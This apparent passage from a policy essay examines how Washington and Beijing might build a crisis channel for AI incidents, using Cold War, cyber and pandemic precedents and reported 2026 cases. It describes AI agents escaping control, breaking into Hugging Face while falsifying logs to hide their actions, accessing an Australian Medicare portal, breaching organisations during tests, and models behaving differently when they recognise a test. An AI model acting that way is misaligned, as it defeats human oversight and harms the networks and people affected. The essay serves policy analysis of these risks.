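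A separate body, the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to UDN, the Pentagon's principal director for China and a deputy head of the PLA office for relations with the Americas led the two sides, which discussed adding channels of communication. The group is a natural place to draft the crisis memorandum that Beijing announced in September, though neither government has said that the group is doing so.

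Global Times (2026) calls this the group's fourth meeting. An earlier version, the Crisis Communications Working Group, first met by video on 28 and 29 October 2020, according to a Pentagon statement on Defense-Aerospace. If the count starts there, the group has met four times in six years, too rarely for its members to know each other well. Milley made his first call to General Li the day after that first meeting ended, so defence officials had been discussing crisis communication at a time when Beijing thought it might be facing a crisis.

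The Chinese navy described both MMCA sessions in 2026 as carrying out what the two presidents had agreed. Officials routinely use such language, but it also serves as Chinese officers' permission to attend. Their Soviet counterparts in 1980 could present their work as separate from the Kremlin's quarrel with Washington. Chinese officers present theirs as a product of good relations between the leaders, so they have little to say in its defence when those relations turn bad.

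### The cyber contact of 2015

Civilian specialists have had similar chances. In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack companies to give its own firms a commercial advantage. They also set up a dialogue on cybercrime to go with the new hotline. By the end of 2016 the officials in charge had met three times, agreed on guidelines for requesting help and rehearsed a case together.

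This contact worked best on ordinary crime, where both sides wanted an arrest. It was much less useful when one government suspected the other. American officials believed that Chinese state hackers had stolen the personal records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. After the first meeting, in December 2015, Xinhua reported that an investigation had found the theft to be criminal rather than state-sponsored. US officials had used a technical channel to ask about an intrusion and had received an answer, but they had no way to check it and did not publicly endorse it.

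Commercial hacking from China did fall during this period. In June 2016, FireEye, an American security company, reported a steep drop that it said had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The police contacts therefore can't have caused the early part of the decline. FireEye linked the decline to changes within China and to American pressure.

The Trump administration reorganised the talks and held one session on law enforcement and cybersecurity, in October 2017. The series then lapsed as the trade dispute grew. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking companies for the Ministry of State Security, and officials accused China of breaking the 2015 promise. By then there were no regular meetings to support the hotline that officials might have used to raise the complaint.

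### The disease control centres in January 2020

American and Chinese disease specialists had a stronger foundation because they had worked together for years and the heads of the two national disease control centres knew each other. Robert Redfield, the American director, spoke to his Chinese counterpart, George Gao, on 3 January 2020, three days after the city of Wuhan announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. A Chinese government white paper published that June lists another call on 8 January.

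The speed of that first call supports the case for specialist contact, but the two scientists, though able to speak frankly, still needed a government's permission for the most important step, sending a team. According to *The Plague Year*, Lawrence Wright's account in The New Yorker, Gao said there was no evidence that the illness passed between people. Redfield doubted this because several of the patients belonged to the same families. He offered to send a team, but Gao wasn't authorised to accept it, and a formal American request brought no invitation.

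China's health authorities also controlled the most useful piece of technical information, the virus's genome. State laboratories had worked it out by the first days of January, and on 3 January the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish their findings without approval. The sequence became public on 11 January, when Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, let an Australian colleague post it online. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Moderna and American government scientists used the sequence to settle the design of a vaccine two days after it appeared.

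Washington had weakened the connection too. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the American centre had cut its staff in Beijing from about 47 to 14 over roughly two years. The centre had also ended the post of an American epidemiologist who worked inside its Chinese counterpart, and she left in July 2019. Nobody knows whether she would have learned of the outbreak sooner, but learning of outbreaks early was one of the benefits of having her there.

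### Possible partners on AI

The obvious American partner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests advanced models for security risks. Its engineers understand how agents behave and already work with the American AI companies. But CAISI also has orders to assess rival countries' AI, and in 2025 it published an unflattering evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Commerce Department also writes the export rules for chips. Chinese specialists might reasonably wonder whether their answers would be used in the next evaluation or export ban.

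CAISI has no exact equivalent in China. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network that includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Its members could discuss testing with CAISI, but the association has no power to make a Chinese company hand over records or shut down an agent.

For a live emergency, China's national computer emergency response team (CNCERT) looks more useful. It handles attacks on Chinese networks and has long worked with similar teams abroad. Its natural American partner would be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, since CAISI tests models and does not defend networks. But each team would be asking for help from a body that publicly accuses its government of hacking. In December 2024 CNCERT accused American intelligence of hacking two Chinese technology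 companies, and the American agency regularly publishes warnings about Chinese state hackers.

The rivalry has also affected other technical forums. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export restrictions. Any agreement on AI contacts would need to state that export rules do not forbid exchanging incident data.

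### What engineers could share

Engineers could exchange a good deal without revealing how a model works. To trace an escaped agent, the receiving side mainly needs to know where it has been:

- the addresses of the servers it used, with the times;
- the accounts and stolen passwords it used;
- digital fingerprints of any software it left behind;
- the commands that stopped it, or that failed to.

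Security teams already trade the first three of these items after ordinary attacks. None of the items requires the model's code, its training data or the numerical weights that determine its behaviour.

Records from an agent's operator may not be enough to show what the agent did. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Engineers would therefore want to compare the operator's records with records from the network that carried the traffic, and would need to agree beforehand on time zones and formats. Specialists could do this preparation at regular meetings, but leaders could not do it during an emergency.

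Some technical facts are riskier to share, because an explanation of how an agent escaped may describe a software flaw that nobody has repaired yet. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report newly found flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American researchers have warned that Chinese intelligence services get access to them. The US government also keeps some flaws secret for its own use. A sensible rule would be to send the agent's traces at once and the details of the flaw after it is repaired.

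Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting with "selective sharing". The two sides would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, including ones already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The Hugging Face attack would suit a first meeting well because each team could say, without revealing secrets, which records it would have wanted on the first day and how long it would have needed to supply its own.

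At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed exchanges on how to build test environments that can contain advanced models, and on how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. Laboratories in both countries have these problems, and better containment in one country protects the other. Governments could still worry about helping a rival, since a laboratory that can test a powerful model safely can also develop it faster.

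### A habit of talking

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, makes the most direct case for starting talks now. Kelly and colleagues argue in the title of their September 2026 article that, before the first AI crisis, "Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking". In May, in *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall had described the institute's own attempt to begin one. They wrote that their quiet work in Shanghai and Beijing, including testing frameworks and building relationships, was the kind of foundation that serious dialogue requires.

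INCSEA supports this view to some extent. The US and Soviet navies had held seven years of reviews before the invasion of Afghanistan and ten before the Korean airliner was shot down, so the officers who dealt with those crises already had a procedure and some reason to trust it. But the reviews began in 1973, in a friendlier period, and the AI specialists may not have ten years. They could partly make up for this by meeting every month instead of every year and rehearsing with invented incidents.

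Regular talks between specialists would also need limited aims. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the planned AI contacts as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. It notes that they include no means of enforcement or verification. INCSEA did not limit the size of either fleet, and Soviet admirals might have been much less relaxed if it had. AI engineers would probably talk more freely about a shared incident if nobody expected them to settle which models each country may build.

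### When governments cancel the specialists

Beijing's cancellation of the specialists' own meetings in August 2022 counts against this view. The MMCA, the closest thing the two militaries have to a technical forum, was among the first contacts to be cut, and it resumed three months after the defence policy talks did. If specialists kept talking when officials stopped, the MMCA should have been among the last contacts to be cut and the first to resume.

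The objection defeats the strong form of the view, because officers, police and scientists work for governments and stop when told to. Chan, who favours technical exchange, says it matters to have a "green light from the top in China" before the exchange begins. The same leaders can later withdraw their approval.

Unofficial specialists have done better at staying in contact. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and it continued through the break of 2022. Shortly before the September summit, two of its participants, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals on keeping AI away from nuclear command systems. Jiang's included a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The experts can work out ideas while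 officials are not speaking, and some of them know each other well after seven years. But they have no access to a company's servers or a government's secrets, so in an emergency they could do little more than tell each other whom to call.

A weaker form of the view still holds, because some contact can continue after a meeting is cancelled. When the Soviet delegation stayed away in 1985, captains still had their signals and attachés still had a procedure for reporting incidents. Much less remained when the MMCA meeting was cancelled in 2022, though the encounter rules stayed in force on paper. Engineers in an AI arrangement could follow the navies' example and agree on data formats and contact lists to use between meetings, or if meetings stopped. A government could order its engineers to stop using those too, but that would take a separate order.

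## The view that a channel changes little

Some sceptics doubt that an answer to the failed calls would have been worth having, although the other explanations of the failures all assume it would. They argue that governments back down because of what they stand to lose, and that a rival's message is hard to believe and easy to exploit. If they are right, an AI channel could be open every day, with trained people at both ends, and still make little difference.

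### What ended earlier crises

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 ended without a hotline. The US Navy had blockaded Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev both feared a nuclear war. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. A hotline would not have changed the blockade or the bargain. In 2023 Beijing refused the American call about the balloon, and no fighting followed.

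McClure (2016), in *The U.S. Response to Russian Pre-Election Meddling*, drew a similar lesson from Russia's interference in that year's American election, writing that warnings may not be enough unless the other side believes the threats behind them. Anyone who agrees would put less effort into the channel and more into defending networks and building the ability to retaliate.

However, the missile crisis also suggests that a channel can help. Letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to pass through embassies and translators, and Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on Moscow radio so that it would reach Kennedy sooner. Their interests explain why they settled, but both feared that an accident would start a war before their messages arrived. A faster link would have reduced that danger, even though it would not have settled the dispute.

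The case for a channel is stronger for AI accidents than for disputes over missiles or Taiwan. If an AI agent escapes by mistake, both governments want it stopped, and the danger is that one doesn't know the other wants this too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Chris Meserole, an American specialist on AI policy, as saying that an accident with a military AI system would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate once the other side mistook it for aggression. He also argues that diplomatic channels help even where trust is low.

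### Whether to believe the message

According to Tom's Hardware, one proposed use of the channel is to tell the other side when an autonomous system has done something that could look like an attack. A government that had ordered a real attack could send the same notice and gain a few hours if the other side held back to check.

Invented numbers can illustrate how far such a message should change the receiver's mind. Suppose an American official learns that a Chinese agent is inside a power company's network, and she thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Beijing then says it was an accident. Suppose Beijing would send this message in 90 per cent of accidents, but also in 60 per cent of attacks.

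In 200 such incidents, half of them accidents, the official would receive the message 90 times after an accident and 60 times after an attack. The message would be true in 90 of those 150 cases, so receiving it would raise the probability of an accident from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent. That increase would persuade few officials to call off preparations to retaliate.

The result is very different if the message comes with evidence that an attacker would find hard to supply. If such evidence accompanies 90 per cent of accidents and 10 per cent of attacks, then over 100 of each she would receive it 90 times after an accident and 10 times after an attack. When she receives it, the probability of an accident is therefore 90 per cent.

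The calculation depends on the ratio between the two rates. The message alone multiplies the odds of an accident by 1.5 (90 divided by 60), while the message with evidence multiplies them by 9 (90 divided by 10). The answer also depends on what the official believed beforehand:

| Chance of an accident before the message | After the message alone | After the message with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
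| 20% | 27% | 69% |
| 5% | 7% | 32% |

During a standoff over Taiwan, an official might start near the bottom row. Even with good evidence of an accident, she would then think an attack about twice as likely. Claims of an accident would also become less convincing if attackers learned to make them. If every attacker did so, the message alone would lower her estimate that the incident was an accident from 50 per cent to 47 per cent.

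Nobody knows the real rates, since neither government has published a case of sending the other such a notice. But the exercise shows that the channel's designers should work on providing evidence, which helps even when the two governments distrust each other. A more senior sender or a warmer tone helps only if an attacker could not imitate it.

### What would count as evidence

Evidence that an incident was accidental is useful if a government could easily supply it after a real accident but would weaken its own attack by supplying it. An early report may be the simplest example, because few attackers would willingly give up surprise by reporting an intrusion before the victim had noticed it.

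If the activity stops when the sender said it would, that is also useful evidence, because an attacker would have to abandon the operation to provide it. The evidence is less convincing if the intruder has already copied the files it wanted. A government that ordered the intrusion could also stop it on time, so the receiver learns that someone now controls the agent, but this does not rule out that someone sent it.

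Records are most persuasive when the receiver can compare them with its own or with those of a company in a third country. A list of server addresses proves little if the victim already has them, but it proves more if it leads the victim to intrusions it had missed, because an attacker who sent such a list would be giving away its own hidden access.

Sharing any of this evidence can reveal secrets. A list of the networks an agent entered may show which defences failed, and a description of its methods may show what the model can do. More convincing notices are likely to reveal more, so a government trying to protect its secrets will tend to send the least convincing ones.

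Proof that a government did or did not order something can be especially hard to share. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) examines a network of more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, that planted pro-Kremlin disinformation in the material used to train AI models. The operation was identified by intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors, not through records from the AI systems. A government that learns through spying who was responsible usually can't show its evidence without exposing the source.

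Sharing technical traces without describing the model reduces the disclosure problem for a commercial agent. It helps much less with a military or intelligence system, whose existence may be secret. Either government might prefer to say nothing about such a system, even though the other side would be most likely to mistake that kind of system for a weapon.

### The message to Moscow in October 2016

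In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed that they could use the link between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs) for cyber incidents. The Obama administration first did so on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, when it sent a message about what the White House later called "malicious cyberactivity" aimed at state election systems, according to a press report reproduced by Election Law Blog.

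The fullest account of the exchange is in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. The American message alluded to a 7 October public statement in which US officials blamed the Russian government for hacking the emails of American political organisations. The message also mentioned the scanning of state election systems. According to a senior official quoted by NBC Philadelphia, it said that international law, "including the law for armed conflict", applied in cyberspace and that the United States would hold Russia to it.

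McClure notes that the message avoided saying who was responsible for the hacking. This may simply have been to stay accurate, at least about the scanning, because the United States had said in the October statement that it could not yet attribute the scanning to the Russian government.

American officials and observers described the choice of channel differently. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, told the committee that using it was not escalatory and that it answered a frequent Russian complaint that Washington bypassed official channels. But an unnamed senior official said that using it "was part of the messaging", and James Stavridis, a retired admiral, called it "a dramatic step" in The Independent. Almost any message will look dramatic on a link that has been silent for three years, which is a problem for an AI channel meant to carry ordinary questions.

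The two sides exchanged eight messages, four each, but only three had any substance. The United States sent additional technical information about the activity. Russia denied any connection with it and said that Russia had also been a victim of some of the same activity. The United States could learn very little from this denial, because a guilty government would have denied it too. The answer might have been more useful with records of the attacks on Russia that the United States could check.

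The committee found that the warnings "may or may not" have tempered Russia's behaviour. Senior officials told the committee they had believed that their warnings worked and that Russia did little or nothing more afterwards. Avril Haines, Rice's deputy, thought President Barack Obama's warning to President Vladimir Putin in September had deterred Russia from manipulating the vote itself.

It also found that much of the activity continued. Russian military intelligence officers probed county election websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida as late as October. Days before the election, they sent more than 100 emails containing malware to Florida election officials. Senator Mark Warner said in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Policy Response to the Russian Interference in the 2016 U.S. Elections* (2018) that it was "perhaps impossible to know" whether the American steps had prevented something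 worse.

The 31 October message alone deserves little credit or blame. It followed several in-person warnings, including Obama's, and Rice said that Washington thought it had already made its point in September. The message did add to the warnings Obama cited two months later in *Statement on United States Actions in Response to Malicious Cyber Activity* (2016), when he said that the penalties he was announcing followed "repeated private and public warnings".

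For an AI channel, the episode is good evidence that a message achieves little when the receiving government has ordered the activity and intends to continue it. It is weak evidence about accidents, because the sender was complaining rather than explaining its own mistake.

### What a refusal reveals

Defenders of hotlines reply that a caller learns something even from an unanswered call. In August 2016, for example, John Brennan, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency, warned Alexander Bortnikov, the head of Russia's Federal Security Service, against interfering in the US election. Bortnikov denied it but promised to tell Putin. *Facing a Russian Cyber Attack, Obama Officials Struggled To Respond* (Miller, 2017) reports that Brennan usually heard back within an hour when he asked Bortnikov to pass something to Putin. This time he never heard what Putin thought.

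Brennan could notice the silence because he knew how long a reply normally took. American officials don't have that baseline with Beijing. China has stayed silent when it considered itself the injured party, so an American who treated silence as a sign of guilt in an AI emergency could easily be wrong. In the earlier illustration, if Beijing were equally likely to stay silent after an accident and after an attack, its silence would not change the odds.

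Regular tests would make an unanswered warning more informative. If the Chinese office had answered every weekly test within an hour for a year and then did not answer a real warning, Washington could probably rule out broken equipment or an empty room. It still could not tell whether an officer was waiting for permission or the leadership had chosen not to answer.

### Bargaining and false assurance

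Sceptics in each capital also worry about what their side would have to give up to get a channel. Chinese suspicion had already derailed the Geneva talks, and there are doubts in Washington too. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, as saying in May that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI.

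Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported. He says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each government could therefore suspect the other of using safety to slow it down, and the one that wanted the channel more could have to make concessions on chips or tariffs to get it.

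The two governments have reached one agreement on AI despite this distrust. In Peru in November 2024, six months after talks in Geneva went badly, they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal". Bargaining therefore does not always prevent agreement, although this agreement stated a principle and did not require either side to answer an urgent question. McGuire himself says that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

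A channel can also create false assurance if people expect more from it than it can deliver. Two days after American officials proposed an "alert mechanism" in New York, four people familiar with the plan told Politico that it was simpler than it sounded, according to Taiwan's UDN. They described it as basically a direct line between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, with no formal body of experts behind it. One called it "nonsense" in scientific or technical terms. They spoke before the summit, and the design may have improved since, but neither government has published anything that contradicts their description.

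A government could also use the channel to excuse weak controls at home. Officials asked why a company had released a poorly contained agent could answer that they had a direct line to the other side if anything went wrong. Chinese critics of military hotlines make the related argument that safety links encourage risk-taking. For AI, the sceptics' argument assumes only that politicians like inexpensive measures, and a telephone line costs far less than inspecting laboratories.

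The replies about faster messages and informative silence do not answer this objection. The 2016 warnings show that even well-informed officials can believe a message has worked while the activity continues. The domestic reporting rules that Paul Triolo proposed would help, because officials cannot pass on a warning they never receive. But these rules would mostly apply after something has gone wrong. The two governments would still need separate rules on how companies test and contain their agents, and the September agreement includes none.

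## What governments would know in an AI emergency

All four explanations of the failed calls come from emergencies in which both governments quickly knew what had happened. After the 2001 collision, the State Department was calling in its diplomats within an hour, and nobody doubted whose aircraft were involved. After the Belgrade bombing, China's leaders knew that American aircraft had dropped the bombs and wanted to know whether Clinton had ordered the attack.

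Governments might know far less at the start of an AI emergency. The affected government may not notice an intrusion for weeks, neither government may know whose AI agent is responsible, and the records that would identify it may belong to a private company. Even an official with full authority to answer the phone would then have little information to share.

### How long the 2026 incidents took to surface

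Agents built on OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Huxiu dates the agents' activity from 8 July, which would make the delay 12 days.

The delay was much longer in the Australian case. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Australia is a close American ally, so hostility between the governments can't explain the delay. A hotline between Washington and Canberra could have shortened it only if someone in Washington had known about the access.

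According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April. The earliest breach became public 91 to 120 days after it happened, depending on the day in April. Anthropic may have told the affected organisations sooner.

| Event | Began | Who learned of it, and when | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
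| EP-3 collision | 1 April 2001 | The US State Department, the same day | Under an hour |
| Hugging Face attack | 11 July 2026 | The public, through Hugging Face, on 16 July | 5 days |
| The same attack | 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, that its own agents were probably responsible, on 20 July | 9 days |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | The Australian government, on 10 September | 84 days |
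| Anthropic's test breaches | April 2026 | The public, through Anthropic, on 30 July | 91 to 120 days |

These lags measure different things, and three AI incidents are too few to give a typical figure. The lags also exclude undiscovered intrusions, so the true delays may be longer. All three incidents involve American companies, which may reflect how much those companies disclose as well as how safe their systems are. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, published on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, that some recent incidents came to light only because the companies disclosed them.

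People would notice a destructive attack much sooner. Doctors would know within minutes that a hospital's computers had stopped working, and engineers would see a power station shut down. But they could not tell from the damage who had caused it, and a government facing a blackout has less time to find out than one that discovers an old intrusion in its records.

### Establishing whose agent it was

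Suppose the agents had attacked a Chinese ministry in July and events had followed the same timetable. During the four days between the disclosure and OpenAI's finding, Beijing would have known about the attack, but Washington could not have named the company involved. An American official who answered the phone promptly and honestly might have mistakenly said that the attack had nothing to do with the United States.

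A more careful official would have separated the government's own actions from those of American companies' systems. The government could check whether any of its agencies had ordered an operation and say so, but it could not promise that no American company's system was responsible until the companies had searched their own records.

According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November. He asked how one government could assure the other that it was not attacking. To give that assurance, a government would need to know which system was responsible, who was running it and whether an official had ordered its actions.

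No single office is likely to know all of this. The company that made the agent may be able to identify it but cannot speak for the intelligence services. The intelligence services know what operations they have ordered but may never have heard of an experiment at a private laboratory. The official on the phone would have to combine answers from both, and either answer might take days.

Governments could identify the model and still not know who was running it or what it had done. A customer in a third country could be running an agent built on an American model. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so anyone can run them on their own computers, and the developer then has no record of what the model did. In that case, Beijing and the company might have nothing useful to report, even if both wanted to help.

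Sisson adds that a country under attack might struggle to tell whether an autonomous system was following orders or had malfunctioned, gone beyond its instructions or fallen under an outsider's control, according to The Straits Times. If an outsider had taken control, the operator could truthfully admit that the agent was its own and still not know who had been directing it.

Automated defences could confuse matters further. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns that one country's defensive AI might respond on its own to suspicious activity, and the other country might take the response for an attack and retaliate. Each government's records would then show the other side moving against its networks, and each might believe that the other had started it.

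American and Chinese experts quoted in the same report think that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. OpenAI took nine days to trace the July attack to its own agents. Al-Sayed explains that this gap could be so dangerous because the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests Washington might consider using nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, which could include cyberattacks. Some ordinary military networks also share equipment with nuclear command systems, so an agent could reach those systems through them.

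Jiang's proposed military hotline would let one government tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Judging by the evidence from July, a government could honestly say only the last of these in the first few days. Officials should be ready to send that message early and to say when they expect to know more, even though it would be the least reassuring of the three. Whether the other side believed any of these messages would depend on the evidence sent with it.

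### The Chinese cargo ship

An AI system can also mislead a government about its rival without escaping human control. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to stop the ship.

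Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays CNN's account of how the report came about. A special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and officers treated it like any other. Shortly before the planned operation, officials checked the report more closely and found the mistake. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that they stopped the operation before anything happened at sea, and the ship continued its voyage.

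CNN relied on anonymous sources, and the later accounts rely on CNN. Four sources said that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship. According to Hindustan Times, only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air, but Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes these details to all four. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. One source's remark that the report "almost started a war" is a judgement about what might have followed a boarding.

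Neither government has confirmed the story. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A defence official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", but remains committed to verifying its intelligence rigorously. According to Huxiu, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson claimed to know nothing about it.

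Huxiu also suggests that the near miss led to the AI channel, because news of it broke two days before the talks in New York, though it concedes that neither government has connected the two. The dates don't support a link to the news story, since the governments had been planning a September session since at least July. But American officials would have known about the mistake since the spring, and it may have influenced them privately.

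A notification system would not have helped before the boarding, because American officers believed the report and did not know there was an AI incident to disclose. They could have asked Beijing what was on the ship, but a military that suspects a ship of carrying nuclear components has a reason not to warn the government whose flag or companies may be involved.

If the boarding had gone ahead, the crisis would have looked much like the older ones. The crew could have reported it at once, and Beijing would have known which country was responsible. Washington might then have publicly defended the operation for hours or days before discovering the chatbot's part in it. Telling China the truth would have meant admitting that American forces had boarded a ship because of a mistake that nobody had checked.

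Ynet relays CNN's view that the episode illustrates the danger of people making serious decisions on false information from an AI system, which is more immediate than the danger of AI getting out of control. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions. That understanding would not have ruled out the operation, because people took part at every stage. People also caught the mistake. The Maritime Executive reports that similar errors had happened before, according to CNN's sources, and that the US military has no common guidelines for catching them.

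### What companies have to report

A government cannot pass on a warning that its own companies have not given it. Lianhe Zaobao's commentary *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素* argues that the leading AI companies in both countries do not currently supply the information the channel would need, and treats this as a more urgent problem than connecting the two capitals.

According to the commentary, no US federal law or regulation explicitly requires AI companies to report safety incidents and dangerous capabilities to the government. Two bills on reporting, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies prom, in that accord, to find and fix safety problems, but it does not require them to tell a regulator and sets no deadline for doing so.

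The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on a system for reporting data leaks, hacking and other AI incidents to the government. The force is not a regulator, so its recommendations will not be binding unless they become enforceable rules. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head the force, Gizmodo reported. Clayton is well placed to ask the intelligence agencies whether they ordered an operation, but Chinese officials may be reluctant to send technical details to an office under the head of American intelligence.

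Some states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. They have 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred.

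California defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts in some circumstances. An agent that secretly read files on a foreign government's server might not qualify, though Beijing would want to know about it.

China's deadlines are far shorter. The Cyberspace Administration's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a relatively serious incident to their supervising agency and the police. If the incident is major, the agency has another half hour to tell the national authorities. Most other network operators have four hours to inform the provincial cyberspace office, which has one more hour to report a major incident to Beijing. An operator that does not yet know the cause can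 send the basic facts first and the rest later.

On paper, news of a major attack should reach the national authorities within an hour and a half if the target is a Chinese power company, and within five hours if it is an ordinary company. But the measures do not single out AI agents, and they mainly cover harm to networks and data in China. They would help Beijing learn quickly that an American agent had broken into a Chinese network. It is much less clear that they would require a Chinese AI company to report that its own agent had broken into an American network.

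| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No explicit duty on AI companies | – | – |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No duty to notify; companies promise to find and fix problems | – | None |
| California, from January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | State emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers | State authorities | 72 hours |
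| China, critical infrastructure | Operators | Supervising agency and police | 1 hour |
| China, most other networks | Operators | Provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |

Even a short deadline might achieve little, as the July attack shows. If every deadline had run from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, a report would have been due within hours under the Chinese rules, by 23 July under New York's and by 4 August under California's. The earliest report would still have arrived nine days after the attack began. This assumes that the rules would have covered the incident, which is far from certain.

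A company can also avoid learning facts it would have to report, and strict deadlines give a careless developer some reason not to look too closely at its agents. The duty to report would therefore work better alongside a duty to monitor agents and keep records of what they do. In the Australian case, monitoring would have mattered most if much of the 84 days passed before OpenAI noticed the access. If OpenAI knew early and took weeks to tell the Australian government, a reporting deadline would have mattered more.

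### Proposals for a notification threshold

The two governments still have to decide which incidents to tell each other about. Proposals for such a link predate the September agreement. In 2024, an article in Lawfare, an American website on national security law, suggested that the two countries set up a new line covering both civilian and military AI, or formally agree to raise AI incidents over their existing lines.

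Triolo would set the threshold at unauthorised access by an agent, and Chan expects it to be serious harm. According to VOA, Sisson instead divides possible incidents by cause, with accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research in one group and deliberate attacks using AI in the other. Her division does not set a minimum level of seriousness.

None of the 2026 incidents is known to have involved an American company's agent in a Chinese network, or a Chinese company's agent in an American one. The table treats each incident as if it had happened between the two countries.

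| Incident | Triolo: unauthorised access | Chan: serious harm | Sisson's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Yes | Probably not | Research accident |
| Access to the Medicare portal | Yes | No serious harm known | Probably an accident |
| Anthropic's test breaches | Yes | No serious harm known | Research accident |
| Cargo ship report | No | Only if a boarding had caused harm | Neither |

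Triolo's threshold would have required a notice in all three hacking cases, while Chan's might not have required one in any of them. The cargo ship report falls outside all the proposals because no agent broke into anything and no AI system acted by itself. To cover such cases, the governments would need to add military decisions based on false AI output, and each would then have to admit mistakes that its armed forces would much rather keep secret.

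Thresholds based on harm can also delay warnings. Investigators usually learn the full extent of the damage last, so officials waiting to see whether an incident was serious enough could miss the period when a warning would help most. Officials can apply a threshold based on unauthorised access as soon as they know the access happened, but this could produce too many messages. According to Huxiu, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 1,664 incidents of AI systems getting out of control between February and 9 August 2026, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. Most did no real damage, and the count depends on a broad definition, but an unfiltered channel could easily bury an urgent warning.

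A threshold based on the type of network affected might avoid both problems. Jiang has proposed special protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and officials could use a similar list to decide what to report. If an agent entered a hospital's or power company's network without authorisation, officials would have to send a notice at once, before anyone knew whether it had done damage. They could report entry into an ordinary website in a weekly summary.

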